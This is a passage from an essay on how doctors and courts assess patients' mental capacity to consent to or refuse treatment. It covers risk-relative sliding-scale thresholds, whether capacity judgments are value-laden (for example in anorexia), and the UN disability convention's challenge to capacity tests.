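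If Joe accepts the operation, little is lost if he turns out to lack capacity, because the treatment is good for him. With *A* at 1 and *H* at 1 for his consent, the threshold is 0.5. If he refuses, he may die, so we can put *H* at 9, which raises the threshold to 0.9. If his doctor, after talking to him, thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he has capacity, he may accept the operation but not refuse it. This is the consent–refusal asymmetry, and it arises even though Joe's abilities and the doctor's opinion of them stay the same.

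If ten patients like Joe refuse surgery and each has a 0.8 chance of having capacity, then on average eight have capacity and two do not. If the doctor honours every refusal, the expected harm is two times 9, or 18. If the doctor overrides them all, it is eight times 1, or 8. The formula therefore favours overriding all ten, so on average eight capable people undergo surgery that they had the right to refuse.

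Pugh objects that Douglas counts only one side of the danger. Overriding a capable patient's refusal also becomes a more serious wrong as the decision becomes more important, because important decisions do more to determine whether a life follows the person's own values. Pugh gives the example of women who refuse medical intervention in childbirth. If *A* for the ten patients is also 9, the total for overriding them all is 72, against 18 for respecting all their refusals, and the threshold falls back to 0.5.

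The threshold thus depends on the ratio of *H* to *A*, so multiplying both by ten does not change it. High stakes alone do not justify requiring more proof. A defender of the scale has to show that, as decisions become more dangerous, the harm to incapable patients (*H*) grows faster than the wrong to capable ones (*A*). If a patient has a 0.8 probability of being capable, the refusal stands unless *H* is more than four times *A*. Douglas's argument may well succeed for a frightened man who would thank his doctors a week later, but it is much weaker for a Jehovah's Witness who would regard a forced transfusion as a lasting violation.

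Pugh thinks that reasons to respect a person's choice take priority over reasons to promote their interests. Pugh meant this ranking for choices known to be autonomous, and it does not settle what to do when a patient's capacity is uncertain. If the priority meant making *A* larger than *H*, the threshold would drop below 0.5, and doctors would have to honour refusals from some patients who probably lacked capacity. Pugh does not draw that conclusion, and few people would.

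### Who decides how bad the outcome is

Someone has to choose a value for *H*. A surgeon who regards death from a treatable infection as a catastrophe may set it at 9 for the woman who refuses amputation. A colleague who thinks amputation would give her only a short, miserable extension of life may set it at 2, which gives a threshold of about 0.67. If both put her chance of having capacity at 0.8, the first will override her and the second will not, even though they agree about her mental state.

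Culver and Gert describe a similar case under Drane's scale. Two doctors examine a patient with puzzling symptoms, who refuses further tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. One doctor thinks the symptoms are harmless and judges him competent. The other thinks they are dangerous, finds his reason inadequate, and judges him incompetent. The doctors reach opposite conclusions about his competence because they disagree about his disease.

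Berg and colleagues suggest that the doctor can weigh harms and benefits by the patient's own values. The surgeon would then have to ask what losing a leg means to this woman. This is an improvement, but it is harder to do when it is most needed, because a doctor who doubts a patient's capacity may also doubt whether her present values are really hers. The doctor then has to rely on what she used to say, or on her family. Most writers also do not leave the valuation to the patient. Among the 30 publications in which Berens and Kim could identify a view of well-being, 15 relied mainly on an objective or shared view, 6 mainly on the patient's own, and 9 on both.

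The calculation also has to include the harm of compulsion. The repeated sedation that Ms C faced would have made forced treatment worse for her even if she lacked capacity, which lowers *H*, and worse still if she had capacity, which raises *A*. An assessor who considers only the death that treatment would prevent will set the threshold too high.

Mark Wicclair, the scale's most persistent critic, says that it is an outcome test, because a standard that depends on the likely result is "result-oriented" when it ought to be process-oriented. Drane replied that the outcome is one factor in one class of decisions, not the standard itself. His reply holds as long as a patient can make the dangerous choice and still be judged capable. At a threshold of 0.9, a patient who clearly understands the facts and gives consistent reasons may convince the doctor and refuse. With *H* at 99, the threshold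 is 0.99, and no bedside interview could justify that much confidence. The doctor would then reject every refusal of that kind, which would make the assessment an outcome test.

Culver and Gert support this point with the case of a severely depressed man who refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy (ECT, which treats depression by inducing a seizure under anaesthetic). He knows that his illness is probably reversible and that he will die without treatment. If he felt slightly better one morning and agreed to treatment, nobody would question his competence. Culver and Gert ask what he could do to prove himself competent while still refusing. If his doctors have no answer, they are overriding him because of what he chose.

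Drane's third level is more vulnerable to this criticism than the formula is. Under the formula, a high *H* requires more confidence in the patient's abilities but does not limit the patient's reasons. Drane rules out purely idiosyncratic reasons. An assessor applying that rule to Ms C, who would not live without her "sparkle", could find that she lacked capacity because of what she valued, even if her abilities were not in doubt.

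Wicclair adds that the scale empties doctors' promise never to override a competent patient. If a patient becomes incompetent whenever the danger is great enough, the promise is true by definition. Brock replied that the promise would be empty only if the assessor needed no reason to find a patient incompetent other than wanting to override the choice. Whether his reply succeeds depends on the same question of whether a patient determined to refuse can pass the assessment.

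Culver and Gert would call the depressed man competent and openly override his refusal because it is "seriously irrational", meaning that it would bring death or grave permanent injury with no adequate reason for accepting it. They count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people regards it so. They think this would protect patients better than the sliding scale, since doctors would have to defend overriding a competent patient. Buchanan and Brock reply that the law would have to abandon competent patients' right to refuse, and that people with unusual values would be called irrational. Culver and Gert think clinicians and courts could keep to a strict definition. That is hard to believe given doctors' history of judging patients' competence by whether they agree with the doctor, though this history is an equally good reason not to trust doctors to set *H*.

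### Capable of yes but not of no

Neil Manson, quoted by Pugh, writes that a person deciding rationally must understand both a course of action and "the implications of inaction". Joe needs the same facts whether he consents or refuses. Culver and Gert conclude that if he is competent to accept the operation, he must be competent to refuse it, since the point of finding him competent is to let him decide either way. If his doctors would set aside a refusal, he never had the decision, even if he consents. Lawlor defends the asymmetry but still sees a danger of bad faith in a doctor who asks for a decision and will accept only one answer.

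Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, object to setting the standard for competence by risk. They think a measure of how dangerous a decision is cannot rationally fix a point on a measure of how hard it is. Refusing a blood transfusion, for example, can be very dangerous but very easy to understand. Pugh reports that they also argue that the acrobat and cake examples beg the question, because both assume that competence has something to do with safety.

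Defenders have answered the charge of incoherence in different ways. Buchanan and Brock admitted that the result was surprising but thought it acceptable. Brock also argued that consenting and refusing are separate decisions, reached by different reasoning, but this is weak because the patient has to compare the same two futures either way. Lawlor's answer is better. He says Joe has the same ability whether he consents or refuses, but the two answers require different levels of it. Den Hartogh compares the decision to arithmetic, where a wrong answer is some evidence that a person cannot do the calculation and a right one shows that they can. The comparison works only where others can be certain which decision is right.

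Schöne-Seifert distinguishes two things that people call asymmetry. In the first, the standard for competence depends on which option the patient picks. In the second, it depends on which options are available, so a patient might be competent to accept or refuse nose drops for a cold but not to accept or refuse treatment for severe neurological damage. She thinks the first is implausible and the second needs a separate argument. Den Hartogh is among the defenders of the sliding scale who would drop the first kind and keep the second.

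However, if consent and refusal must meet the same standard, a high standard for refusing Joe's operation must also apply to consenting to it. A confused patient who gladly agreed to a safe operation would then be judged incapable, and somebody else would have to consent for her, usually to the same operation. To avoid that, Buchanan and Brock kept a lower standard for consent. But Wicclair warns that a very low standard lets doctors treat patients who agree as capable whatever their mental state, so that agreement from someone who has understood nothing counts as consent.

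Much of this dispute is about what the word "capacity" refers to. Berens and Kim found that 16 of 17 publications that took competence to depend partly on circumstances outside the person favoured a moving bar for ability. None of the 9 that took it to depend only on the person's abilities did so. A rule that grants authority for one answer and withholds it for the other is unusual but not contradictory if "capacity" means the authority to decide, but it makes no sense if "capacity" means a set of abilities. In Joe's case, the formula does not change his abilities, and his chance of having capacity is 0.8 before and after he answers. If the doctor writes "lacks capacity to refuse" in the notes, the phrase is misleading because it reads as a finding about Joe's mind when it is partly a judgment about what would happen to him.

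### Better evidence in place of a higher bar

Pugh would keep one threshold for every decision and ask the assessor to investigate more thoroughly as the danger rises. Raising the threshold means fewer refusals are wrongly honoured but more are wrongly overridden, whereas a better investigation can reduce both mistakes. With the ten patients at 0.8, an assessor would wrongly honour two refusals under a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly override eight under a threshold of 0.9. An assessor who could find out which two lacked capacity would make no mistakes.

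To show what better evidence might be, Pugh adapts an example from the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot, who recently agreed to move into a care home, breaks his leg in a fall and tells hospital staff that he does not want to go back. The nurses think that he is depressed and does not understand the risks of living at home. An old-age psychiatrist might show that he is not depressed, which would prevent the staff from wrongly overriding him. His daughter might report that he has always said the opposite, which would be a reason to talk to him again before accepting what he says now.

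Doctors should not investigate every decision this way, because doing so uses up staff time, can distress patients, and may damage their trust in their own judgment. Pugh therefore accepts a milder asymmetry, in which the doctor makes a basic check if Joe consents and a thorough one if he refuses, but applies the same standard to both decisions.

This seems the most defensible form of the scale, and it is close to what MacDonald did for Ms C. But it still needs a threshold. Her case remained finely balanced after his inquiry, and a ward doctor with an hour to decide will often be left with something like 0.8. The law then needs a rule for the remaining doubt, and any fixed threshold reflects some view of how *H* compares with *A*.

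### Where the law stands

In the English case *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson protected refusals made for irrational or non-existent reasons, but he also endorsed the ability version, holding that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Berens and Kim report that British courts have often referred to this idea since, and that clinicians widely accept it.

American law is less definite. Berg and colleagues observe that legislatures often do not specify how much ability a person needs, beyond vague words such as "substantial", and leave the degree to courts or clinicians. American doctors therefore have room to use a sliding scale even where no statute requires one. American law on committing psychiatric patients was closer to Culver and Gert's proposal in 1990. They report that every state except Utah allowed involuntary commitment on grounds of mental disorder and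 danger, regardless of whether the person was competent to decide about going into hospital.

English law on minors also resembles openly overriding a patient's decision more than requiring greater capacity when the stakes are higher. In *Re R* and *Re W*, in the early 1990s, the Court of Appeal accepted that a court could overrule a young person's refusal of treatment even where their consent would have been enough to authorize it.

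The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now provides the test for people aged 16 and over, and it does not include Lord Donaldson's scale. The Act presumes that people have capacity unless incapacity is more likely than not, and it makes no exception for dangerous choices. In the formula's terms, the threshold is 0.5 for both consent and refusal, as if *H* and *A* were always equal. Joe's 0.8 is above that threshold, so he may refuse his operation.

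The seriousness of a decision can still matter under the Act, because the patient must understand the foreseeable consequences and an assessor can look for better evidence before reaching a conclusion. But a judge who demanded near-certainty before accepting a dangerous refusal would reverse the burden of proof. With *H* at 9 and *A* at 1, Ms C would have lost her right to refuse dialysis.

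## The case that process cannot be judged without values

Both sides in the dispute over the sliding scale assume that a doctor can first find out how well a patient uses information and then ask how well she needs to use it. In *Unreasonable reasons* (2012), Natalie Banner, then a philosopher at King's College London, doubts that the first step is purely factual. An assessor can test a patient's memory without judging how a fact ought to have affected her, but Banner argues that saying she has failed to "use or weigh" the fact involves exactly that judgment.

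If Banner is right, better interviewing will not solve the problem, and supporters of the process test lose one of their main reasons for preferring it, its neutrality. The legal scholar Cressida Auckland explains that because the test separates the choices the state must leave alone from those it may override, people generally assume it must be neutral about the values, beliefs and reasons behind a decision.

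### Failing to weigh a fact

A doctor can check retention, and much of understanding, by asking the patient to repeat what he heard ten minutes ago. She cannot observe whether he weighed the information, so she has to infer it from what she told him, what she knows of his beliefs and wants, and his decision. To conclude that he did not weigh the information, she needs a view of what difference it should have made.

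Banner describes a man standing at traffic lights. Somebody warns him that a lorry is speeding down the road and ignoring the red lights, and he seems to understand, but he steps in front of it. An onlooker would say that he had not used the warning, although she has no access to his reasoning. She bases this on what he did and on the assumption that he wanted to stay alive, which would have made the warning a reason to stay on the pavement.

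The verdict depends on the assumption that the man wanted to live, since a man who wanted to die would have used the warning well. A brain scan could not show which verdict is right. An injury might explain why he did not respond as he should have, but calling his response a failure requires a standard for how a person with his aims should respond.

Banner calls such judgments normative, meaning that they concern how something ought to go, not that they are moral judgments. The philosopher Louis Charland had separated a descriptive part of the subject (what capacity is and how to measure it) from an ethical part (whether the person ought to keep the right to decide). On that division, researchers can build measuring instruments and leave the ethics to lawyers and judges. Banner replies that the descriptive part already contains a norm, because nobody can score how well a patient weighs information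 without one.

The best-known instrument is the MacCAT-T, a semi-structured interview that Grisso and Appelbaum developed with a colleague to assess the four abilities. Assessors who use it agree with each other fairly well. But Banner points out that developers calibrate such tools against the judgment of expert clinicians, so the agreement may show only that assessors have learned to apply the experts' standard. Charland (2006) similarly argues, in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, that a competence test's results must be statistically reliable and also fit what people already accept about who is competent. That puts him closer to Banner than her criticism of him suggests.

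A judgment that depends on a norm need not be arbitrary. Banner compares blood pressure, where calling a reading high implies that the patient ought to bring it down, and hardly anyone objects. The difficulty comes when clinicians and patients disagree about the norm, and she takes two patients from later work by Culver and Gert to show how this happens:

- A severely anorexic man refuses feeding through a nasal tube. He understands the treatment, agrees that he may die without it, and appreciates that the decision is his.
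- A woman with chronic depression will probably die unless surgeons remove an ovarian tumour. She grasps this and can discuss the options, but the decision has no emotional significance for her. She is ambivalent about whether she lives or dies, and will not consent.

Read literally, the English criteria let both of them refuse. But clinicians would hesitate to say that either had capacity, and Banner thinks this is because they are applying norms that the criteria leave out.

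Some real patients resemble the anorexic man. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, discusses interviews in which people with anorexia did well on the MacCAT-T but said their values and sense of identity had changed. One of them said, "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin." Such patients also come before the English courts. In 2023 a woman with an eating disorder was considered able to conduct her own court case but not to decide about her treatment, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Re Patricia MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005* (2026).

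Banner finds the same kind of judgment in the way assessors treat beliefs and emotions. English judges have relied on mistakes of fact as evidence of incapacity. One woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied that she was pregnant, and another refused a necessary hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two adult children. Too little emotion can also count against a patient, as with the depressed woman, and so can panic that paralyses the will. Banner does not turn any of this into a rule. Requiring patients to believe their doctors would disqualify people who reasonably dispute a diagnosis, and Mr C kept his right to refuse amputation although he thought he was a famous doctor. She is most cautious about values, because she knows of no standard for telling a value distorted by illness from one that is merely unusual.

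### Measuring the choice by the person's own values

Assessors can keep their own values out by using the patient's, as the President's Commission did in part. In 1997 Ian Kennedy proposed that an assessor should doubt a patient's capacity only if the decision did not reasonably follow from beliefs and values the patient had already expressed, whatever they were. This test still involves a norm, because people sometimes act against their own aims and an assessor has to notice when they do. But most people would accept that norm for themselves, and it is enough to explain the lorry example, where the man's step is a mistake because he wants to live.

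Banner answers that a person's values can come from their illness, and that the anorexic man's refusal follows from what he cares about most. She cites a Court of Appeal case about a chronically depressed woman with borderline personality disorder, who refused food until her life was in danger and gave a clear and rigorous account of her reasons. The judge said that "this very self-awareness and acute self-analysis" made him doubt whether she had made a true choice.

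That remark mattered less to the result than Banner implies. According to Mental Health Law Online's *B v Croydon Health Authority*, the court held that tube feeding was part of the treatment for her mental disorder under section 63 of the Mental Health Act, so as a detained patient she could not refuse it even if she had capacity. The judge's reasoning is worrying in itself, because if both confusion and unusual clarity suggest incapacity, nothing a patient says in support of her refusal can help her. Culver and Gert described the same problem for the depressed man who refused ECT.

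Kennedy's comparison works best when an illness is recent. The woman with the tumour presumably cared whether she lived before she became depressed, and her family may be able to confirm it. With anorexia, the assessor may have little to compare, because the illness can last for years and the values a patient held before it may be those of a child. *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia* (2018) covered 70 severely ill patients, who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years.

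In *Hidden Substance*, Freyenhagen and O'Shea (2013) make the same objection to a wider range of neutral tests, which hold people only to values and norms they accept themselves. Their example is Lucy, a fictional patient modelled on interviews with people who have anorexia. She is close to death, still feels too fat, and minds gaining weight more than dying.

| Neutral test | How Lucy does |
|---|---|
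| Her beliefs and desires do not openly conflict | Passes, because she puts thinness and control above everything else and acts accordingly |
| The choice expresses her enduring identity | Passes, because she regards her commitment to thinness as part of herself |
| She would not reject her values on learning how she came by them | Passes, because she could trace them to overbearing parents and social pressure and still keep them |
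| She could have chosen otherwise | May fail, but so might Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could "do no other" |

Luther supposedly could not recant, but his stand was still his own. A test that relies on compulsion must therefore distinguish unhealthy compulsion from other kinds, and Freyenhagen and O'Shea think no value-neutral test can do this.

Lucy is an imperfect example because she also doubts that she is as ill as her doctors say. An assessor could therefore find that she fails to appreciate her condition without judging her values. Grisso and Appelbaum deal with such patients under appreciation, but they count the belief that only thinness has value as a distortion of reality. Freyenhagen and O'Shea are right that this is a value judgment, since a measurement could show that Lucy is wrong about her weight but not that she is wrong about what matters. Banner's anorexic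 man is a clearer example because he accepts all the facts.

A defender of neutrality can accept that Lucy has capacity. Freyenhagen and O'Shea reply that even John Stuart Mill, who opposed interfering with people for their own good, confined his principle to those "in the maturity of their faculties", and that illness may take this maturity away. They admit that their examples rely mainly on intuition, and someone who agreed with the decision to let Ms C refuse dialysis might not share it. The consequences of finding a patient capable also vary. English doctors who found Lucy capable could still detain her and feed her under mental health law, as the *Croydon* decision shows. They could not use that law to operate on the woman with the tumour, because removing it does not treat her depression, so whether they could override her refusal would depend on the capacity test.

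### Radical interpretation

Banner and the psychiatrist George Szmukler later suggested how an assessor might judge beliefs and values without simply consulting their own. Their paper, *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2013), borrows a method from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone could begin to understand a speaker whose language and thoughts were wholly unfamiliar. In his account, the interpreter has to assume that most of what the speaker believes about their shared surroundings is true, which he called correspondence, and that the speaker's beliefs are broadly consistent with one another, which he called coherence. The interpreter can recognise a mistake or an oddity only by making these assumptions.

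On this view, an assessor looks at how a belief connects with the rest of a person's life before deciding that it is a symptom. A patient with anorexia who insists that she is fat may also have beliefs about self-worth, control and beauty that give the claim its meaning. Banner and Szmukler do not offer coherence and correspondence as tests that a person must pass. Everyone holds some false and conflicting beliefs, and a demand for consistency would disqualify most people.

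They work through the case of Mr Blythe, a composite of several patients. He is a 52-year-old financial adviser who has been irritable and euphoric for three months. He has flown to New York to watch his favourite dancer, put down a deposit on a Jaguar he does not need, and telephoned clients in the early hours with investment ideas. His wife locked him out, neighbours called the police, and he is now refusing treatment on a psychiatric ward. He understands that he could lose his job if he stays in hospital. He also concedes that he might lose everything on his investments, but thinks the chance of winning is worth the risk. On a narrow reading, he weighs the information well enough, and confidence is an asset in his job.

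The assessors then talk to other people, including a senior colleague who says that Mr Blythe's investment record is modest at best and that he is unlikely to get the partnership he expects. Mr Blythe can give no reason why he should now succeed brilliantly, has no plan for failure, and has not considered that clients might resent a call at one in the morning. He is risking a marriage of more than 20 years to a woman he calls his only friend, and he will not or cannot discuss what losing her would mean. Banner and Szmukler think all this points towards incapacity, but they do not give a verdict.

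Most of what turns up, though, concerns facts, such as how his investments have done and how clients react to being woken. An assessor could record the problem as a failure of appreciation without mentioning values. The case is good evidence for Pugh's advice to investigate more thoroughly when the stakes are high, but it is less useful for showing how to judge a patient who has the facts right and whose values fit together. Interpretation would show that Lucy's commitments are more coherent than most people's.

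A wider inquiry could also make it easier to override people's decisions, because an assessor who looks into someone's whole life will find inconsistencies. Banner and Szmukler reply that context more often makes a strange belief understandable, and that an assessor should check the conclusion with colleagues, people who know the patient, or a court. They accept that such an inquiry may take several interviews, which an emergency department can rarely manage. They also warn that the conversation may change the patient's values while the assessor is trying to learn them.

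Many assessments do not raise this difficulty. In a study of recently admitted psychiatric inpatients that Szmukler worked on, researchers used the MacCAT-T to inform a clinical judgment of capacity. Of the patients they judged incapable, 60% clearly did not understand why doctors were proposing treatment and what it would involve, could not retain the information long enough to state a decision, or could not make a choice. No more than about 40% would therefore have lost the right to decide solely because of how they appreciated or weighed the information. Only some of these cases would raise a question about values, because patients can also fail to appreciate plain facts.

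The value problem therefore affects a minority of cases, at least on psychiatric admission wards, though perhaps a larger minority than the figure suggests. Holroyd (2012) argues in *Clarifying Capacity* that understanding can involve values too. To recognise that she is ill, a patient must accept that her state falls short of some norm of health and that this is bad. Two people who sleep equally badly may disagree about whether they have a health problem. A patient who does not think she is ill will see no point in treatment, and an assessor may record this as a failure to understand. However, hardly anyone disagrees about whether a heart attack is a health problem, and a patient too confused to follow the conversation fails to understand whatever norms of health she accepts.

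### The ability to value

In the United States, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose adding a fifth ability to the usual four. They start from an ordinary decision about a flu vaccination. Someone may know all about the side effects and the risk of flu and still have no reason to choose either way unless something matters to her. If she cares about her own health, her neighbours' health and her convenience, she can rank them and act on the ranking. A value in their sense differs from a desire, because people can want something that they consider unimportant, whereas to value a thing is to think that it matters. They divide the ability into four parts, any of which can fail:

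- Having values: a severely depressed patient "refuses" treatment only because nothing matters to her, including what the doctors do.
- Reaching them: a patient's terror of needles overrides his own earlier wish for treatment.
- Reasoning with them: a man with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him, then repeatedly refuses over two days when a junior colleague tries to take him to theatre.
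- Acting on them: a person with an addiction concludes that he should not take a drug and then gives in to the impulse.

A failure in one part justifies a finding of incapacity only if the impairment is substantial and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explains it. Most people who give in to an addiction are still competent, and mixed feelings are common, as Mrs Candura's changes of mind about her leg show. Harcarik and colleagues would ask whether passing moods dictated each of her answers and whether a disorder explained them.

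They avoid judging unusual values by having assessors ask whether a person can value, not what the person values. One of their test cases is a man who wants surgeons to remove a healthy limb because it feels alien and distresses him. He compares a future with the distress to a future without the limb, decides, and acts on the decision. He has a disorder and an extraordinary aim, but they find nothing wrong with his ability to value. They also mention that amputation sometimes brings such patients relief. On their own account that should make no difference, and a reader may wonder whether they would be as confident about him if amputation never brought relief.

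Harcarik and colleagues assess patients with anorexia case by case. One woman described wanting to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, then shaking and being unable to do it. They see this as a failure to act on a decision she had already made. Other patients feel torn between wanting help and wanting to run from it, which may show that they cannot reason their way through the conflict. Someone like Lucy, who is not torn, has values, uses them and acts on them, so by this test she keeps the right to refuse unless she fails to appreciate her condition. The proposal stays neutral about values, but it misses the patients for whom Freyenhagen and O'Shea thought neutral tests inadequate.

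Appelbaum has objected to additions of this kind. Before clinicians adopt a new criterion, he wants evidence that it distinguishes people who are impaired from those who are not, and that different assessors reach the same result with it. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no such data. They reply that the existing four abilities can cover their cases only if assessors stretch appreciation to include valuing. This is a fair point about Grisso and Appelbaum's handling of anorexia, but Appelbaum's worry about reliability remains. Harcarik and colleagues say that assessors cannot measure the ability with a checklist, and that a patient who has no values may look just like one who cannot reach them.

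### Whether the outcome test comes back

Banner anticipates the objection that her view brings back the outcome test. Her "ought" limits how information, values, beliefs and choice can reasonably connect, but it does not pick out correct decisions. Two patients may hear the same facts and choose opposite treatments, and both can satisfy it.

This reply works for most cases. If a patient wants to live, knows the antibiotic will save him and refuses it for no reason, an assessor can see that his choice doesn't follow from what he wants and knows, without judging whether living is worthwhile. But the anorexic man knows the facts, ranks thinness above survival, and chooses accordingly. An assessor who still finds him incapable must object to the ranking itself or to the way he came by it. An objection to the ranking is also an objection to the refusal, because someone who ranks things that way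 will naturally refuse. In this small group of cases, the result is hard to distinguish from that of an outcome test. If he kept the same ranking but accepted the tube, his choice would clash with his values and Banner's rule would call for a closer look at his consent, but it is hard to imagine a hospital asking for one.

An assessor has a better answer if the objection is that the value comes from illness. English law already requires an impairment, and Banner insists that assessors identify it before they look at the decision, because otherwise anyone with strange values could lose the right to decide. Assessors can do this with dementia or a head injury, but in anorexia an extreme attachment to thinness is part of what leads doctors to the diagnosis. Freyenhagen and O'Shea add that the diagnostic manuals rely throughout on words such as "excessive", "undue" and "unreasonable". An appeal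 to illness therefore moves some of the value judgment from the capacity assessment to the diagnosis. That still gives patients some protection, because doctors work from published diagnostic criteria and often make the diagnosis long before anyone disputes a particular refusal.

Holroyd tests the value-laden reading against a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and dies. To someone without that faith, she gives purity of soul far too much weight against life, just as the anorexic patient gives thinness too much. Yet people are much more willing to respect her refusal. The philosopher Adrienne Martin offered two explanations that do not depend on the Witness having capacity. One is that her faith unifies her life, so respecting her autonomy means respecting choices based on it. The other is that religious practices deserve respect as sources of meaning for whole communities.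 Holroyd replies that anorexia can also unify a life, and that online groups that encourage thinness also give their members meaning. Letting a person who lacks capacity die to honour an institution would also treat her as a means.

Holroyd leaves the puzzle unsolved. The impairment requirement settles it in practice for a Jehovah's Witness with no disorder, who never faces the test. It helps less when a Witness is also depressed, because the assessor must work out whether the decision comes from faith or depression. The assessor may also be tempted to accept a decision based on a familiar religion but reject one based on a private conviction.

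Others conclude that assessors should stop claiming neutrality. Hass (2022) holds that assessors cannot rationally exclude judgments about a patient's values, and that trying to do so sometimes harms patients. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen judges the values a test relies on by whether reasonable people could accept them. He and O'Shea favour testing a person's general skill in perceiving and responding to what is good for them, which someone can have and still make a bad decision. They want the standards stated openly so that the public can contest them, with extra weight given to the views of people who have had the disorders in question and of their carers.

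Being open about the standards would be better than relying on an assessor's private sense that something is wrong, but it would not make the standards good. Psychiatrists once hospitalised people for homosexuality, and many members of the public would have agreed with them. Freyenhagen and O'Shea take that history as a reason to set a very high threshold for treating people against their will, even people found to lack capacity.

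## The case for replacing capacity tests

Banner, Freyenhagen and O'Shea want assessors to admit which norms they apply, but would still let them take away some people's right to decide. Other critics go further, in opposite directions. A United Nations committee holds that nobody should lose the right to decide because of how well their mind works, which would leave patients free to refuse treatment even if they would fail a capacity test. Some American doctors and philosophers hold that, at least in certain cases, doctors should ask directly how much harm a refusal would do and whether forcing treatment would be better.

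### Article 12 of the disability convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and 174 states had ratified it by July 2017 (Scholten and Gather 2017, *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*). Article 12 obliges these states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to act on them, for instance by signing a contract, marrying or refusing an operation. The article does not make clear whether guardianship is allowed. *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, neuroscience, and criminal legal capacity* traces this ambiguity to a compromise between negotiators who wanted the text to allow guardianship and those who did not.

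In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, read the article as a ban. The Committee separates legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills. It holds that these skills vary, but that everyone has legal capacity by virtue of being human and a lack of skill cannot justify removing it. The Committee points out that the law once denied legal capacity to married women and ethnic minorities too. States may still restrict it for reasons such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, provided the same rule applies to everybody.

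The Committee rejects the status, outcome and functional approaches. It objects that states apply the functional approach in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that its users presume they can accurately assess "the inner-workings of the human mind" and then deny a core human right to anyone who fails the assessment.

### Whether the functional test discriminates

The charge of discrimination is easy to support in England, because a patient who cannot weigh the facts loses the right to refuse only if an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Mental capacity*, defend capacity tests but accept that Parliament may need to revisit this requirement. In the 1990s the Law Commission thought the arguments finely balanced and kept the requirement to stop others from taking over people's decisions prematurely. Ireland left it out of its 2015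 capacity Act to try to comply with the Convention. That removes the explicit distinction between people with and without an impairment, but it exposes people with no impairment to a finding that they cannot weigh information.

The Irish change would not satisfy the Committee, which objects to rules that discriminate in effect as well as in purpose. Any test of understanding will fail more people with dementia or intellectual disabilities than other people. Functional tests do discriminate less than status tests, because a disability alone does not take away anyone's right to make every decision. *The relationship between capacity and credibility* (2025) reports this as a common defence of functional tests, but it does not show that they avoid discriminating in effect.

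The UK Supreme Court considered the discrimination argument in *A Local Authority v JB*. According to expert evidence, JB could not understand, use and weigh the fact that a sexual partner must be able to consent and must in fact consent. His side argued that requiring him to do so set a separate standard for disabled people. Lord Stephens answered that the need for consent applies to everyone. But most men never have to show that they understand this rule before they start a relationship, and the law deals with them afterwards if they break it.

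A better answer is that understanding, unlike sex or race, bears on whether a refusal expresses what the person wants. Suppose the 75-year-old woman with the gangrenous foot refuses amputation because she thinks the foot is only bruised. Her surgeons learn that she does not want to lose a bruised foot, but not whether she would rather die than lose a gangrenous one. If they treat her refusal like that of a patient who has understood, she may die for a reason she would not have accepted.

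Ruck Keene and colleagues also deny that capacity law depends on seeing into minds. Across a group of patients, a low score on a short test of memory and orientation is associated with impaired capacity, but no score settles whether a particular patient can make a particular decision, so the assessor has to give reasons. They accept that capacity is partly a social construct. In JB's case, a lower court did not include the partner's consent in what he needed to understand, but the Court of Appeal did, so people with the same abilities could have capacity under one ruling and lack it under the other. They think it is better for courts to draw such lines in public than to pretend that the lines are natural.

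They compare capacity assessment to judging the age of a young asylum seeker who has no papers. No medical test can fix the age precisely, but the law must treat the person as either a child or an adult. The Court of Appeal has described the interviews used to decide this as a "sophisticated and disciplined form of subjective assessment". They also mention a scheme that depended on whether a dying person had six months to live, which caused such injustice that its administrators abandoned the cut-off. The Committee would like the law to abandon the test of mental capacity in the same way. Whether it can depends on what would replace the test.

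### Support and the best interpretation of a person's will

The Committee wants states to provide supported decision-making, in which other people help a disabled person reach and express a decision but do not make it for them. The person may choose trusted supporters, call on an advocate or people with similar experience, or use an unconventional way of communicating. They may refuse support or end it at any time. Other people must be able to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's wishes. States must protect people from threats, deception and manipulation, but respect their right to "take risks and make mistakes".

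If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee would have others act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Doctors treating an unconscious patient would presumably ask her family and friends what she would have wanted, and follow their answer even if the doctors thought it was bad for her.

States may not run this system alongside the old one. They must abolish guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making, along with laws that permit forced psychiatric treatment. Doctors must respect a disabled person's decisions even in a crisis. If the woman still thought her foot was bruised after every explanation and offer of help, her wish to keep it would be clear, and the surgeons could not operate.

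### Who decides when the will is unclear

Scholten and Gather argue that replacing capacity tests would harm many of the people the Convention protects. During a severe psychotic episode, a patient may refuse treatment and so take a risk she would reject when well. If doctors accept her refusal, they protect neither her health nor her ability to live by her own values.

Supporters may also gain too much power. Suppose a man with advanced dementia murmurs something about an operation, and his son tells the surgeon that it means no. Under a law that recognises substitute decision-making, the son is deciding for his father, and the hospital can ask whether he is doing it properly. If the father always keeps full legal capacity, the refusal counts as his own. He alone is responsible for it, and a court will struggle to find a decision by the son to review. The Committee recognises the danger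 and requires a way to challenge supporters, but it does not explain how a challenger could show that the son had misread his father.

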